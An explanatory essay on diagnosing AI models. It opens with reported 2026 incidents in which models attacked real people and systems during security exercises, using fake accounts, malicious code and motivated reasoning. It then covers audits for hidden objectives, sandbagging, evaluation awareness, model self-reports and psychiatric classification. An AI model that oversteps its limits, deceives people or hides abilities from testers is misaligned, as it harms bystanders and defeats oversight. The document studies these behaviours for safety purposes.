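The incident report lists several contributing causes. The model pursued its goal persistently. The exercise was hard, and in several runs a mistake in the prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. The instructions did not forbid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

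The mistake in the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the model misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly. The open internet connection can't fully explain the behaviour either, since most runs went as intended and the models differed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) were affected. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35 runs (3%). The comparison is rough because conditions varied between runs, but it suggests that something about Mythos 5 itself contributed.

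In August, nobody could say whether the model had recognised that its targets were real. In its reasoning, it called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's first statement, which was about the need for a broader conversation on how to evaluate capable agents safely.

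### Replaying the incident

If Mythos 5 attacked a real person only because it lacked information, supplying that information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested this by replaying the worst run from just before the model submitted the malicious code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

An agent on a long task periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The summary in this case contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly implied that real people were part of a simulation. The AISI researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Each replay continued for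 up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the results of the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. In separate replays, the researchers stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 replays. This is unlikely to be luck, because a model that did so less than about 89% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of doing it in all 25. The attacks continued even though the clarifications had changed the model's answers, which is strong evidence that missing information was not the main cause. They also continued after the researchers removed the misleading words, so those words were not necessary for the behaviour at this stage.

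The researchers then added a section to the summary forbidding the model to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The clear prohibition made a large difference, so its absence from the original instructions probably mattered, but a model that ignores it 12% of the time is still dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that an operator would often put a task's limits in the system prompt or the user's message instead, where a prohibition could have a different effect.

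When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such files. It also argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain these errors.

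Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably using "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether they let it finish the task. The one-sidedness of the arguments is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a model needed bad arguments only to reach the wrong answer, and mistakes would mostly favour that answer even without bias. A stronger sign of motivated reasoning is that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often as it continued the task, although the evidence did not support this.

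Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But the result depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

To see whether the problem extended beyond one transcript, the researchers also built 100 simulated security exercises with a stated target and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

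| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it held back | Runs in which it said its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful | under 10% |
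| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles | under 10% |

A model's reasons matter as much as how often it makes an attempt. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mainly because it expected to fail. OpenAI's later models made more attempts, a trend that UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported from tests run before GPT-6 Astra's release. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit before finishing.

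Anthropic and AISI agree that the behaviour in the incident was serious. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarises Anthropic's finding as severe overreach and dishonesty. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree over whether newer models have improved because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit training, because the newer Anthropic models also recognise tests much more often.

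Anthropic's work on other incidents provides some evidence that training has an effect. When its researchers added more exercises in good conduct to a model's reinforcement learning, the model showed less biased reasoning on a separate test. The experiment tested the proposed cause, which AISI could not do from outside the company. But it measured biased reasoning rather than attacks, and it did not show how much of the improvement in the released models came from the same change.

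### How Anthropic revised its diagnosis of other incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises provided by an outside contractor. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it.

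Tim Hua objected the same day on the forum LessWrong. He argued that all three models had rationalised what they were doing, and urged Anthropic to test earlier versions of them and examine their internal states before deciding what they had believed. On 31 August, Anthropic added two faults in the models to its diagnosis: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It kept the operational failure as a cause. In a fuller assessment in September, which also covered a fourth incident, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

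The most serious of these incidents also involved Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the transcript in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies called 79% of it real. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real at only 1% of its actions. Part of the difference arises because only the copies were asked directly. But the original had also described the evidence as simulated at 72% of its actions, so it interpreted the same material very differently in context.

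In replays, the investigators added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, these signs raised how often it mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it still went out of bounds in about 45%, as it had without them. A single line stating outright that the computer was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

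Timing may explain part of the difference between this result and AISI's replays, in which none of 16 clarifications stopped the behaviour. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits immediately before the model's next turn, the model stopped in 90% of replays, but when the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. AISI's clarifications were in a summary, after which the model had up to 50 turns to return to its plan.

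Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar for a different reason. It was supposed to attack a fictional company but found and attacked a real one with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The replays fit this explanation. In unaltered replays, the model acted on the real company's system about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. A clinician who recorded only the attacks would have put Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 in the same category, although different information stopped them.

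In the third incident, an internal research model recognised a real company and stopped of its own accord, but it backed off in only 5.5% of replays from the same point. When investigators gave it a permitted way to abandon the task, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its assigned target had gone offline. The lack of this option was therefore one cause of the incident, and the environment's designers could have provided it.

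Measurements inside Mythos 5 added less evidence. One tool translates a network's internal activity into sentences. At 234 actions, the model's text referred to the environment as simulated, and at 44 of these the tool produced a statement that the environment was real. The tool's statements are sometimes made up, and Anthropic calls the result only weakly suggestive.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular, which built the exercise, offers a rival diagnosis of the incident with the similar company names. It attributes most of the problems to controls on internet access and says the name overlapped with a real website because of human error. Irregular sees nothing notable about any particular model, because the website's security was so poor that most leading models could easily have broken in. It reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

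Weak security explains why an attack succeeded but not why a model began one. Anthropic gave several models the transcript up to the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company, and let each take the next turn. Opus 4.7 held back about 17% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 82%, so the choice of model mattered. Irregular and Anthropic both have an interest in the answer. The low overall rate indicates how rarely these conditions arose, but not how a model behaves once they do.

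Anthropic then searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding them.

In a companion experiment, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on 80 tasks that Anthropic had flagged because a model could cheat on them, and left out the usual safety training. The resulting model escaped its test environment in 11% of runs of one simulated incident. This shows that training on such tasks can produce behaviour like that of the summer's incidents, but not that it did so in Mythos 5, which was trained differently.

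### Testing the investigators

Qi, Wright and colleagues deliberately spoiled a model, but it scored about the same as the original version on Anthropic's standard automated audits. In a real incident, nobody would have known that the audits were missing something. Researchers can measure how good an investigation is only if they already know the right answer, so some of them plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it, an exercise they call an auditing game.

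Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scorers used in reinforcement learning. The model learned about these errors from invented documents and did things that, according to those documents, scorers overrate, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to find it.

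The result is encouraging for investigators inside a laboratory but discouraging for those outside. However, it comes from only four teams studying one flaw, and documents in the training data pointed to that flaw. A flaw that arises by accident may not leave evidence that is as easy to search for.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes a later, harder game at AISI. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Retraining a model on a single correct demonstration brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an examiner who relied on this method would have wrongly accused some of them.

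Other experiments test whether an investigator can distinguish two motives that usually lead to the same behaviour. A model that wants to please its users and a model that wants a high score from its grader will both give helpful answers as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run without safety training. To separate the two motives, they taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

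Because the versions came from the same run, the trend is good evidence that this training strengthened grader-pleasing behaviour. It is less certain how far this applies to released models, which do receive safety training. The method also depends on the model absorbing the belief the researchers try to teach it, so an investigator would have to check that first.

### When a model recognises the examination

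Evaluation awareness can distort the results of nearly all these methods. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so a test overestimates the danger. A test can also underestimate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

Simulations are less informative when the model recognises them as simulations. In 89% of AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. Its 32% rate of attempted attacks is hard to interpret, although the attacks were out of bounds even in the simulated exercise.

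Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, that would normally put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but this limit applies only to situations that the model treats like the test. The newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or not at all, often suspected that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Its bad results are therefore easier to take at face value than the newer models' good results.

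The design of a simulation also affects the result. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 10% of runs in Qi, Wright and colleagues' simulation of the AISI incident, attempted an attack in 60% of runs in AISI's own exercises, and took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs in Anthropic's September replication. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully in roughly 30% of runs in Anthropic's replication, compared with 1% or less in AISI's exercises. These numbers do not contradict one another, because the scenarios and definitions differed, but none of them measures how often a model misbehaves in general.

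Investigators cannot rely on what a model writes about its surroundings, because Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real. OpenAI has found similar statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. AISI's researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are simulated.

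Good behaviour in a test needs a different check, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. A developer can turn down the internal activity associated with being tested and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with the earlier Claude model, the model behaved worse. An outside investigator without the weights can't do this, and has to make the test more realistic or study transcripts of ordinary use.

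## Interviewing a model and giving it psychological tests

A psychiatrist usually starts with an interview, because patients can describe thoughts and feelings that nobody else can observe. A language model also answers questions about itself, but it learned to do so from human writing, and its developer may have trained it to describe itself in a particular way. A clinician therefore needs to know whether the model's answers reveal anything about its internal states or its behaviour outside the interview.

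### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude

In 2026 an outside psychiatrist assessed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic. The assessment took about 20 hours, in three or four half-hour sessions a week. The sessions were grouped into blocks of four to six hours. Each block was one continuous conversation, and the model had no memory of earlier blocks. The psychiatrist used a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts. It does this partly by encouraging people to say whatever comes to mind, even if it is impolite or nonsensical.

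Anthropic published the results in a chapter on possible welfare in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies its release. It tried the method because Claude has many human-like tendencies, so techniques for assessing people might reveal something about its character and potential wellbeing. Anthropic does not take the results as evidence that the model's internal processes are the same as those in people.

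The psychiatrist found a "relatively healthy neurotic organization", roughly a stable personality with a firm grip on reality and a tendency to worry. The model's main concerns were aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about its identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist noted high impulse control and no psychosis or antisocial behaviour, and described the model as hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word.

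The hyper-attunement makes the other findings harder to trust, because a model that responds to every cue may produce whatever the therapist's approach leads them to look for. Anthropic reports no second examiner, so it is unclear whether another psychiatrist would have found the same conflicts. Some of the conflicts may also reflect what Anthropic trained the model to say. When Anthropic traced the model's frequent remarks such as "I genuinely don't know what I am", it often found training data about Claude's character, and Claude's constitution describes Claude's moral status as uncertain.

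Anthropic predicts from the sessions that the model is likely to judge its own behaviour accurately. But a model has little opportunity to misbehave in an interview, unlike in the agent tasks where early versions of this model deleted files.

The psychiatrist also wrote a standardised test, whose results are easier to compare across models. It has 400 emotionally charged prompts designed to provoke eight psychological defences, such as denial, and 75 control prompts. Claude Opus 4 responded defensively in 15% of cases, Opus 4.1 in 11%, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in 4%, and Claude Mythos Preview in 2%. The downward trend is clear, but another Claude model scored the answers, and its standard for a healthy reply may be the same as theirs.

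### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) at the University of Luxembourg simulated psychotherapy with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for up to four weeks. They told each model that it was the client and they were the therapist. They asked questions from a list written for human therapists, about early years, relationships, failures and fears, and offered reassurances such as "You can fully trust me as your therapist". They then gave the models more than 20 standard questionnaires on subjects including anxiety, depression, autism, dissociation, shame and personality.

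The models described their training as a painful childhood or a source of conflict. Gemini compared pretraining to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once", associated reinforcement learning with strict parents, and called red-teaming "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Grok repeatedly mentioned the "invisible walls" it had met during its later training. ChatGPT's answers were more guarded and mostly about the strain of having to both help people and refuse them. The researchers say none of their prompts described training as punishment or red-teaming as abuse.

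Claude refused to play the client. It said that it had no feelings or inner experience, and it turned the conversation to the researchers' wellbeing. So large models don't inevitably produce such stories, and a developer's choices probably affect whether they do. Claude models don't always refuse, since Claude Mythos Preview later talked to a psychiatrist for 20 hours.

The questionnaire scores depended heavily on how the questions were presented. The GAD-7 is a seven-question anxiety test with a maximum score of 21. In people, a score of 5 indicates mild anxiety, 10 moderate and 15 severe. ChatGPT, in its standard thinking mode, scored 7 when given the questions one at a time and 0 when given them all at once. Gemini 3.0 Fast scored 7 when given them one at a time and 16 when given them all at once. When shown a whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised it and chose answers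 that minimised symptoms. Khadangi and colleagues call applying human cut-offs to models a metaphor rather than a diagnosis, which is sensible given these results.

### A stable pattern or a role

Khadangi and colleagues argue that the answers go beyond role-play. They call the pattern "synthetic psychopathology", without claiming that the models feel anything. The rival explanation is that a model in a therapy session writes what a therapy client would say, drawing on the many therapy blogs and trauma memoirs in its training data.

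In an expanded version of the paper, Khadangi and colleagues tested these explanations in 525 further sessions. They counted how often answers contained any of 11 themes, including training, constraints, shame and fear of replacement. Starting a new conversation for every question should prevent a model from gradually adopting a distressed character as a conversation goes on, but sessions run this way still scored 96% as high on the themes as continuous ones. The researchers also emphasise that the first answers contained the same number of themes in both conditions, but this is to be expected, because neither condition had any earlier conversation at that point.

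The result is good evidence against a character that needs a long conversation to develop, but much weaker evidence against a role the model adopts as soon as it reads the first question.

Another experiment varied only the interviewer's manner, with 25 sessions per style. Each session ended with the GAD-7, given one question at a time.

| Interviewer's style | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
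|---|---|---|
| Warm and trusting | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, reflecting and reframing each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral and structured | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining to engage emotionally | 0.00 | 0% |

The models recognised the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognition can't explain the difference. In another of the experiments, however, warmth made Gemini mention the themes less.

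The models kept talking about training and limits when the interviewer was neutral. When the researchers told them to write in the third person and avoid emotional language, shame no longer appeared in any of the 175 answers, but 60% still mentioned training. Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", and that the setting determines only how emotionally they express it.

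However, training, testing and restrictions are facts about these models, and a model with no disorder would probably mention them if someone asked about its past or its weaknesses. Only the distress would make the pattern look like a disorder, and the distress depended on the interviewer. The researchers' own summary of ten tests rates three results as consistent with role-play and the other seven as inconclusive. Role-play invited by the setting seems the better explanation, at least for the emotional content.

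Several experiments could better separate the two explanations. Khadangi and colleagues suggest telling the model that it is a different system. If it produced that system's traumatic history just as readily, it would be playing a role. They also suggest improving the correction used in their experiment. Telling a model that its story was false did not reduce the themes, but the correction mentioned training and punishment, which may have kept the model on the subject.

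The most useful test would be whether a high distress score predicts behaviour in a new conversation about something else. A model with a lasting fear of error might apologise or refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers did ask for recipes and facts, and some of the answers contained the themes, but they asked within the same conversations.

### What makes a psychological test valid

A valid test for people must meet at least three conditions. A person's answers should be reasonably stable. The questions should also group together as the test's theory predicts. For example, someone who agrees with one statement about worrying should tend to agree with the others. Psychologists call such a group a factor, and the widely used Big Five personality tests measure five of them, including extraversion and neuroticism. Finally, the scores should predict what people do.

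Models' answers are quite stable as long as the wording of the questions stays the same. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models' answers changed with the question format and the order of the options. Models also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given and to choose answers that make them look good. In several of these studies, the factors found in human answers did not appear in the models' answers. Without those factors, a model's "neuroticism" score has no clear meaning, because the questions that contribute to it do not all measure the same trait.

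Psychological tests designed for humans might fail on models because they ask about the wrong traits. To find out, Contreras wrote 300 questions about model behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and asked 25 models each question 30 times. The answers were very stable and formed five factors, which reappeared when Contreras split the data in half.

But the test did not predict behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This accounts for less than 1% of the differences between models. The human ratings were imperfect, but reliable enough that the correlation could have reached at least 0.55.

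Even on caution, which the human raters judged most reliably, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it far more guarded. The models' self-descriptions showed some agreement with human ratings only on wordiness (0.40), and that estimate is uncertain because it rests on 25 models. The study compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a change in one model's answers would indicate a change in its behaviour.

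Contreras also found that on one factor, responsiveness, models' self-descriptions agreed better with AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). The difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason to have people check tests that an AI model has scored, including the psychiatrist's test of defences.

More specific questions predict behaviour better in some circumstances. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), honesty and implicit bias. They compared Big Five statements, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious", with statements about what the model intended to do in the task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific statements predicted risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty about as well as they do in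 people, with an average correlation of 0.40. The Big Five statements predicted almost nothing, though broad traits are weak predictors of single actions in people too.

Within the same conversation, though, a model can read its earlier answers and act consistently with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues used separate conversations, the relationship between self-reports and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy and survived mainly for honesty and implicit bias. For implicit bias, the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its answers were. A clinician investigating a complaint about flattery would therefore learn little by asking the model in a fresh conversation whether it flatters people.

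The evidence for clinical scales is weaker still. Changing the interviewer's manner alone raised the average GAD-7 score from 0 to 13, so the scores are not stable. Khadangi and colleagues also did not test whether the scores predict behaviour outside the interview.

### Comparing a model's account with its internal states

An experimenter can create an internal state in a language model and then ask the model about it, which isn't possible with a person. Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), using a method called concept injection. The experimenter adds the pattern that represents a concept to the model's internal activity, then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. After Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, one model's answer described an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

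The models detected the injections only some of the time. But *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that the production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their correct reports were not just lucky guesses. Lindsey cautions that models never encounter such injections in training or use, and that it's unclear how far the results apply to ordinary conversations.

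*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four criteria, based on Lindsey's definition, for deciding whether a report is introspective:

- The report describes the internal state correctly.
- A change in the state would change the report.
- The model does not infer the state from text it has already written.
- The report comes from a representation of the state, rather than a direct translation of the state into words.

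The third criterion matters most in an interview. If a model writes that it is frustrated after ten failed attempts at a task, it may have inferred this from the record of failures, as any reader could.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that rules out this kind of inference. The researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the model which concept it had been. The text was identical with and without the injection, so it contained no clue. The model had to answer with a number from a freshly shuffled list, so a tendency to write words related to the concept would not produce the right answer. The answers still carried information about the concept, but only with some prompts. This is strong evidence that a model can sometimes report on a past internal state.

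Other results are less favourable. Models cannot reliably tell an injection from a change to the text they receive, so some apparent introspection may only be detecting something unusual. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned. When researchers planted hints to the answers in test questions, models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning. The overview calls the evidence for privileged self-knowledge "mixed".

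Anthropic has compared models' self-reports with internal measurements in less artificial settings. In one task, Claude Mythos Preview tried 847 times to use a broken tool that returned nothing. Internal activity representing desperation rose gradually, and the model wrote comments in its code such as "This is getting desperate". The two sources agree, but they are not fully independent, because Anthropic's measurement mainly reflects the current text and what the model is about to write. It also responds to emotions in any character, including the user. Some of the agreement may therefore arise because the measurement is responding to the text itself.

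### How much weight to give a model's answers

A clinician can draw hypotheses from a model's description of itself, but needs other evidence before including that description in a diagnosis. Eleos AI Research, which assesses the welfare of AI models, conducted 259 interviews with two early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. One version described itself as reluctant to write upbeat corporate prose. When Eleos tested this, the model wrote such texts without protest if instructed to. But when told that the user did not mind whether the texts got done, it declined many of them, which it did not do with other mundane tasks.

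The model also said it preferred creative and complex tasks, but when Eleos offered it a choice, it did not pick them over concrete and simple ones. An examiner could not have told from the interviews alone which of the two claims was true.

The examiner should also ask the same question in several ways and in separate conversations. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to choose between an improvement to its own situation and a small benefit to a user. It chose the improvement 47% of the time when the question was neutral, and 80% when it came from Anthropic's "model welfare team". An examiner who used only one wording would have mistaken part of the wording's effect for a preference.

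A model's report that it is satisfied with its situation is especially weak evidence when its developer has trained it to talk about the subject. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* objects that Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have "learned to give approved answers on self-reports". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the model repeatedly asked the company to check its reports against evidence of its internal states. This is good advice, but the request is also a self-report that training may have produced.

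An interview is most reliable as evidence of how a model behaves in interviews. That behaviour matters because a chatbot that tells a distressed user about its shame and fear of replacement could encourage an unhealthy attachment or reinforce the user's beliefs, whether or not its account describes anything inside the model. A neutral questionnaire would not reveal this behaviour, so an examiner assessing a mental-health product should include long, warm conversations in which the user starts asking how the chatbot feels.

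## How psychiatry built its classification of disorders

To diagnose a patient, a psychiatrist needs a classification that specifies which of the many observations from an interview belong together. American psychiatrists use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association first published in 1952. The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* has a similar structure. The association rebuilt the DSM in 1980, after psychiatrists discovered how often they disagreed on diagnoses for the same patients. Diagnosis became more consistent with the new manual, but that did not show that its categories were the right ones.

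### Symptoms, course and cause

Doctors can group patients by their symptoms, by how the illness develops or by its cause. Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician, wanted doctors to describe symptoms and sort diseases into species, as botanists sorted plants. This method works even when nobody knows the cause, but different illnesses can produce the same symptom, such as fever.

The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin classified mental disorders by their course and outcome. In the late 1890s he separated dementia praecox, in which patients tended to deteriorate, from manic-depressive illness, in which they had episodes and often recovered. Eugen Bleuler later renamed dementia praecox schizophrenia. Kraepelin believed that both conditions had physical causes, according to *Acute and transient psychosis*, but he could not identify them. Two patients with the same delusions may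 have very different futures, so observing the course of an illness provides information that a single examination cannot, but a doctor may have to wait years for it. Patients also fit the two groups less neatly than Kraepelin first thought, and by 1920 he no longer considered the strict separation justified.

Rudolf Virchow, a nineteenth-century German pathologist, looked for the origin of disease in damaged cells. Classifying diseases by cause is usually the best guide to treatment, but doctors can do it only once the cause is known.

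General paresis is the classic example of a syndrome (a group of symptoms that occur together) that was later traced to a known cause. Asylums held many patients with grandiose delusions, slurred speech and increasing weakness, and most of them died within a few years. In 1913, Hideyo Noguchi and J. W. Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the brains of patients who had died of general paresis. Doctors could then use syphilis tests to distinguish it from similar-looking conditions, and from the 1940s they could treat the infection with penicillin. Miller (2026), in *Reframing "Treatment-Resistant" as "Difficult-To-Treat"*, points out that psychiatrists had wrongly regarded these patients as resistant to treatment. The old description of the symptoms was still useful, because pathologists used it to decide whose brains to examine.

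*A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept*, a 2025 review of bipolar disorder, treats a known cause, like that of neurosyphilis, as the gold standard for showing that a diagnostic category is real. Few psychiatric diagnoses meet this standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no blood test or scan can yet independently verify a mental disorder.

### How often psychiatrists disagreed

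Psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry from the 1940s to the 1970s. Its followers placed everyone, sick or healthy, on a continuum from neurosis to psychosis, so they had little use for separate diseases. When Eli Robins and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis submitted a study of suicide to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, the editor deleted nearly all the diagnostic terms, and Robins put them back in the footnotes and captions.

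New drugs made diagnosis matter more, because a doctor who confused two conditions might prescribe the wrong drug. *Nosologomania* describes how psychiatrists began to use lithium for mania, chlorpromazine for schizophrenia and imipramine for depression in the 1950s.

Psychiatrists often confused one disorder with another. Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962), in *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients independently. The two agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases. When both were certain, they agreed in 81%, so confidence made agreement more likely but did not guarantee it.

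In hospital statistics, schizophrenia was much more common relative to depression and mania in the United States than in Britain. To find out whether the patients or the doctors differed, Cooper and colleagues (1969) compared consecutive admissions to an American and an English hospital, and had the project's own psychiatrists diagnose them independently. The project psychiatrists' diagnoses differed less between the two countries than the hospitals' did, so part of the difference came from how the hospital doctors used the terms. The patients also differed somewhat. Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues (1970), in *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders*, examined patients in New York and London and traced most of the difference to the hospital staffs.

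Kendell and colleagues (1971) then removed differences between patients by showing the same videotaped interviews to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries. The tapes showed eight patients, three American and five English, and the two groups had major disagreements about some of them. The American idea of schizophrenia included many people whom British psychiatrists would have diagnosed with depression, mania, neurosis or a personality disorder. This is strong evidence that the two groups were using the word "schizophrenia" differently.

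### Rosenhan's study and its critics

The best-known attack on psychiatric diagnosis rests on much weaker evidence. In January 1973 the Stanford psychologist David Rosenhan published "On Being Sane in Insane Places" in *Science*. He reported that eight healthy people had gone to 12 mental hospitals and complained of voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". By his account, all were admitted and all but one were diagnosed with schizophrenia. They behaved normally from then on, he wrote, but the staff never realised that they were healthy. He concluded that psychiatrists cannot distinguish the sane from the insane in psychiatric hospitals.

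Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist in New York who later led the revision of the DSM, replied in *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer, 1976). Rosenhan had reported that the hospitals discharged these pseudopatients with a diagnosis of schizophrenia "in remission", meaning without signs of illness. Spitzer checked how common that diagnosis was and found that none of more than 300 patients with schizophrenia at his own hospital had received it in the previous year. His assistant asked 12 other hospitals, and 11 answered that they used it for a handful of patients a year at most. The staff had therefore noticed that the pseudopatients were behaving normally and had recorded this with an unusual diagnosis.

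Spitzer also objected that a doctor who believes a false symptom has failed to detect a lie rather than to recognise an illness. This is fair, but it does not show that one symptom was enough to diagnose schizophrenia. Spitzer thought schizophrenia was the most likely diagnosis for someone who had heard voices for three weeks and was distressed enough to seek admission.

Later critics questioned whether Rosenhan's account was true. The journalist Susannah Cahalan searched for the pseudopatients for *The Great Pretender* (2019), and found that Rosenhan's own hospital record described more serious symptoms than he had published. Drawing on Cahalan's work, Scull (2023), in *Rosenhan revisited*, calls the study a successful scientific fraud and argues that it played a crucial role in persuading the American Psychiatric Association to revise the DSM. Psychiatrists already had better evidence for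 revising it.

### Measuring agreement

The 54% agreement that Beck and colleagues found is hard to interpret, because two psychiatrists who guessed would sometimes agree. Kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

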